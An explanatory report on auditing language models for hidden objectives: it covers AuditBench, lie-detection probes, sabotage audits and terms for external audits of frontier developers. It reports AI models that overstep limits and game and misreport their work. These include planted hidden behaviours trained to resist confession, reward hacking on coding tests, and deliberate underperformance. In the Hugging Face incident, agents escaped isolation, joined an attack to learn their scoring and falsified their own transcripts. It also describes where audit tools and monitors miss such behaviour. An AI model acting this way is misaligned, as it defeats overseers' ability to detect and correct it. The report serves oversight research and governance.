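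### The 2025 auditing game

In these experiments, the auditor saw examples of the behaviour from the start. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) tested whether people could find an objective without first being shown examples. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal this. Teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

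*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

This is the best-known evidence that auditors need deep access to find hidden objectives, but it comes from four teams and one model. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the API team. The comparison also can't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, since the data may describe the hidden behaviour in plain words. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a second game from later in 2025, in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

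Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because auditors can't search again for an objective they already know. Researchers have therefore started using auditing agents instead. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described one that held hundreds of test conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Two models learned each behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half.

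The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations, it could chat with the audited model and set that model's general instructions. In 12 of them, it also had one extra tool. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration. After each investigation it named ten possible behaviours, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

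The most successful tools make the model produce text other than an ordinary reply, where training against confession may have less effect. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling has it continue a reply whose first words the auditor wrote. Each tool came in a manual version and an automated one, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together.

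| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Manual text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In one example, the planted behaviour was that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and tools that looked inside the model did not help. But in user sampling, where the model writes users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With automated user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of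 16 on another.

The five white-box tools (the logit lens, two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles) had mixed results. Steering adds a pattern to the model's activations to push its replies towards, for example, honesty. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that researchers can label, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

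The training of the audited model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because these models readily continue text in the style of those documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger method, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which of these kinds of model one with a real hidden objective would resemble.

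These success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed if the tenth was right. An auditor who reported ten suspected behaviours in a model to a regulator would still have to confirm or reject each one.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model received a tool's outputs all at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

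In two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied opening words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The automated versions of these tools avoid much of this problem because one request produces up to 100 results.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Honesty steering often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. The summaries helped them detect excessive deference to users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents that only chatted.

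The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer can see why those features matter, but an auditor has to think of the explanation first, so the judge overestimates how useful a tool would be in practice.

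A larger agent might make better use of the same tools, but there is little evidence of this yet for activation oracles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research from November, reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped auditing agents.

### Why the two studies disagree about access

The 2025 game seems to show that auditors need access to a model's internals, while AuditBench seems to show that they do better without it, partly because the studies compared different things. At least one of the successful teams in the game had both weights and training data. The AuditBench agents had no training data, and each had at most one additional tool.

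The best AuditBench tools also need more access than the label "black-box" suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues liken the agent's basic chat access to what most commercial APIs offer. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all require more, because the auditor has to control the raw text that goes into the model. An auditor with the weights can always do this, but ordinary APIs often don't allow it. Marks and colleagues used text completion and introduced user sampling in their auditing game, so the tools that did best in AuditBench partly come from a game that seems to contradict AuditBench.

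AuditBench is therefore evidence against relying on current interpretability tools, at least when a small agent uses them, but not against giving auditors the weights. Its three best tools require more access than a chat window provides, so its results don't justify an owner offering only that. If the owner won't share the weights, an interface that accepts raw text would provide much of the benefit.

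### Detecting lies from activations

An auditor can also ask, more narrowly, whether a particular reply is a lie. In the third experiment of their study of access, data and computing power, Goyal and colleagues tried to answer this question for four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true. Before the question, the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activations to separate lies from honest replies. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions. For comparison, other classifiers received only the text of the reply, or the text and the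 probabilities the model had given its words.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the AUROC was 0.92 for 100 conversations and 0.98 for 3,000. Without access to any hidden layers, it was 0.90 for 3,000 conversations.

The difference between 0.92 and 0.90 is small, and it is an average over models that vary widely. From the text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's. For Mistral's model, more conversations could also make up for missing hidden layers. A rule about how much access an auditor needs may therefore not carry over from one model to another.

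The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, meaning that about one pair in three was ranked in the wrong order. The new kinds included lies in which the model denied knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and lies in which it made false claims about itself. For a third kind, in which the model changed its usual answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

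More training data made this slightly worse at every hidden layer, although it helped with some combinations of model and lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. A model with a hidden objective might lie without being told to. An auditor should therefore test a probe on kinds of lies it was not trained on, and treat that result as the better guide to its future performance.

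Even a good probe raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 letters contain a lie, the probe will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 100 honest letters. The flags still help auditors decide which letters to read, but a flag alone is weak evidence that a letter contains a lie.

A lie detector also can't catch a selective truth. When the toy lender tells an applicant that an income of 58 would have been enough, the statement is true, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A language model could likewise pursue a hidden objective by choosing which true reasons to mention.

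### Tests that look like tests

Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. As with LIME's perturbed inputs, unrealistic details can reveal the test. A scenario might include an invented company with an implausibly convenient opportunity for fraud, much as a perturbed input might describe a 300-square-metre house at the price of a garage.

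The remedy is similar too, since the auditor can make the tests more realistic and measure their realism. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how easy it is to tell Petri's test conversations from real use, and examined whether giving the auditor real working materials improves it. A good score is encouraging, but it depends on the judge, and the audited model may notice signs that the judge misses.

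Real conversations provide a more direct check. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) took records of real programming work, stopped each at one of the assistant's turns and let the model under test write that turn, so everything the model had read up to that point was genuine. But this method examines only one step at a time, so it can miss behaviour that develops over a long task. The records also usually belong to the owner and contain other people's data, which again raises the problem of who chooses the sample.

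### Planted behaviours and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, because they need to know the right answer to score an auditor. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Auditors can also sometimes compare the altered model with the original, and work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues shows that this can reveal what the extra training was about.

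Training errors can also reveal which models have hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models finished a reply and then invented the user's answer. They traced this to faulty training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, an auditor could have distinguished these models from normal ones without learning anything about their hidden behaviour.

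Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than objectives that arise by accident. AuditBench trained its models specifically to resist the questions an auditor would ask. An accidental objective may lack that protection and show up openly in ordinary conversations, as flattery did in AuditBench.

Planting can damage a model in ways that affect the tools' results. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the models had become worse at general conversation and that their written reasoning was noticeably unlike the original model's. Some could no longer explain a decision. After retraining by a gentler method, the models recovered much of this ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor results in *Pando*.

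More realistic models were not always easier to audit, though. Among the medical models, keeping more medical knowledge was correlated with revealing more about a racial bias, while keeping more conversational ability was correlated with revealing less about a sex bias. Nobody can yet adjust a success rate on planted behaviours to predict the rate on real ones.

### Audits of models in use

Developers already run such audits on models they release. Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each version. A researcher then had two hours to study the results, without knowing which versions had been trained to sabotage.

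The researcher identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless version one below 50%. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging hid this evidence because even the harmless versions sometimes behaved erratically.

An average can easily hide rare sabotage. If 20 of the 2,100 conversations contain sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while the rest score 2, the average is 2.08 instead of 2. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg avoided averages for the same reason when they graded explanations. An auditor should read the highest-scoring conversations, as the researcher did here, rather than rely on a summary.

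The saboteurs in this test were not trained to evade audits. Treutlein and colleagues say they did not test models that hide their intentions, sabotage too subtly to leave clear evidence, or recognise when they are being tested. The result shows the audit can catch a careless saboteur, which is a necessary first check.

Audits of released models have also found behaviour that nobody planted. The conversation-testing agent that Anthropic built for its assessment of Claude 4 found that the model tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic reports that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with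 fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI systems and coached whistleblowers.

All of these are behaviours that the auditors managed to provoke. Researchers can count how often an audit misses a behaviour they planted, but no one has a list of a released model's objectives. Treutlein and colleagues ran their test as a separate exercise, in which the researcher knew to look for saboteurs. Developers could get a more realistic, though still partial, estimate of how often audits miss hidden objectives by mixing models with planted behaviours into their regular audits, without telling the auditors, and counting how many they miss.

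## What an audit agreement with a frontier developer should fix

An outside auditor can use the safeguards described so far only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly admitted auditors by private agreement. A developer that wants a favourable result can therefore negotiate for terms that favour it before testing begins.

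### Terms that protect the audit

The auditor should choose the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence for them. An auditor who can only test the developer's claims can't investigate problems those claims don't cover. The developer can suggest questions but shouldn't be able to remove any. An auditor looking for hidden objectives also needs the right to add questions during the audit, because the first evidence often raises new ones.

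The auditor should also choose the tools and, as in a fairness audit, the data. If random sampling isn't practical, the records should come from a search that someone else can repeat.

The agreement should identify the exact version under examination, including the model's weights and the instructions and filters around it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. The agreement should give the auditor time to repeat the tests after the last change. It should then require the developer to show that the version in service is the one tested, by attestation or by proofs for a sample of replies.

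The auditor needs to query that version as often as the tests require, without showing the developer the prompts. Secure computation, which lets two parties run a test together while each keeps its own material secret, sometimes makes this possible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute.

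A developer can reasonably ask the auditor to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to remove a finding because the finding is embarrassing. The auditor should be free to state where the developer made redactions and whether they affected the conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a security hole, provided the delay has an end date.

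Finally, the two sides should agree on what triggers the next audit. A new model, a major change in training or a serious incident should each be enough. Developers now release new models every few months, so a yearly audit would miss most of them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents based on those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI models. The visit was planned for two days, but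 OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, which excluded the agents' earlier use of unsanctioned message boards in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's systems.

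METR had proposed a broader investigation that would also trace the causes in training and check the remedies. The Decoder reports that METR expected the broader investigation to take weeks or months and accepted that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

| Term | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor chooses the questions | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | Partly |
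| Auditor chooses the data | OpenAI supplied records on request; the last set came from a simple, repeatable search | Partly, by the third visit |
| Auditor chooses the tools | Investigators designed the analysis but ran it on an OpenAI model | Partly |
| Version fixed and tied to the deployed one | The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release | Not applicable |
| Free querying | No queries to the main model | No |
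| Limited redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information; investigators could disclose that it had | Partly |
| Agreed triggers for a repeat | Return visits depended on OpenAI's invitation | No |

The way the investigators checked their data is a useful model for other auditors. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked in the set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

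OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found by searching for the name of the message board. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent that had probably written them, and 93 to the exact action. Because only one message went unmatched, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the set. But OpenAI supplied the messages as well as the transcripts, which weakens the check. By the time OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored them, so the investigators couldn't rule out deletions.

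With the fuller data, the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which they had missed on the earlier visits. They estimate that this happened in about 7% of the transcripts.

The investigators had less control over their tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious code change. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting auditors install an open-weight model from another developer on the secure machines, so that two unrelated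 models read the same transcripts and no data leaves the building.

About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of the research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test what else it would do. Since OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, an agreement could provide for restoring a copy on an isolated machine for the auditor to test.

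OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Better redaction rules wouldn't remove this pressure, because it comes from investigators depending on developers for future invitations.

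Even on these terms, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Transcripts are good evidence about past events like these. The investigators could not say whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, because both questions were out of scope and would have required experiments on the model.

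### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic plans to give its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and they may observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies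 they assess. When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still deciding what the evaluators could access and how they would report.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access varies with the task and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved during training).

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
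|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, with six people over four months | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks | Selected models and tests; nothing published about internal-only models |
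| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This access is much more than the July investigators had, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR asked in October for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to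 deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Some of the publication terms are good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

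Transluce's terms are weaker on publication. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so under these terms the public would not have learned what an assessor found about them.

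### What the accord and the law require

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording lets each developer choose its auditor and negotiate the auditor's access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for this commitment. The terms of those agreements differ considerably from one assessor to the next.

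California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the law did not require a report.

Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed according to The Decoder, provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement prevents the developer from putting off the next audit. But a model released a week after one audit could be in use for almost a year before the next, so the parties would still need to agree on other events that trigger an audit.

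Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only one of these arrangements in which someone other than the developer can decide whether an evaluation happens and who carries it out. However, the article does not require the office to evaluate models regularly.

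In June, Amodei called for a stricter system in which qualified third parties must test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have extensive access, while at the other, many outside auditors have more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators can examine training data and unreleased models and ask staff what a strange result means. But the developer approves them, supplies their machines and can decline to invite them again. Outside auditors can publish what they like about a model's public behaviour and check each other's work, but they can't investigate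 how training produced that behaviour.

Developers have reason to be cautious. Weights could leak, and an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could take them to a rival. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two external testing partners.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two safeguards under discussion in October. The developer's employees would observe embedded teams as they work, and evaluators could not work at two developers at once. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The ban on working for two developers at once seems a reasonable condition for access. Observers are a bigger problem because the developer could learn which tests to prepare for and which employees had talked.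 Logging what leaves the secure room would protect trade secrets about as well, without anyone watching the tests.

Control over publication was the main dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, in early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports and redacts only confidential information. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. This rule gives Anthropic more control over new firms, which have the least bargaining power.

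An agreement should also state what employees may discuss with evaluators and protect those who stay within those limits. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

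An auditor can measure some things well from outside, so developers can use both outside auditors and embedded evaluators. The outside auditors can test the released model, while the embedded evaluators examine its training and internal use. If both run some of the same tests, different results may mean that the developer gave them different models. Developers could pay into a common fund that a third party distributes, so that no evaluator depends for its fee on the company it is assessing.

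### Publishing the terms with the result

When an audit finds no problems, readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor was able to look for them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes that audit reports include an audit card, a standard statement of the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and other resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work.

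In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for deception on their first visit. Suppose they had stopped there and reported finding no falsified transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified passages, a random sample of 10 has a 48% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance. A search can also miss falsified passages in the transcripts it covers, and the investigators later found cases that even their dedicated search for tampering had missed. If a search detects only half of the falsified transcripts, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30 rises to 34%.

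An audit card should therefore include the number of records, how the auditor obtained them and what share of the relevant activity they cover. It should also include how often the search finds known examples, which the auditor can measure by planting some. Readers can then do the calculation themselves. A single grade or the label "grey-box" can't replace this information, although grades are easier to compare, and *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for that purpose.

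The new agreements allow for some of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The declined requests may be especially informative because they show what the assessor wanted to examine but couldn't.
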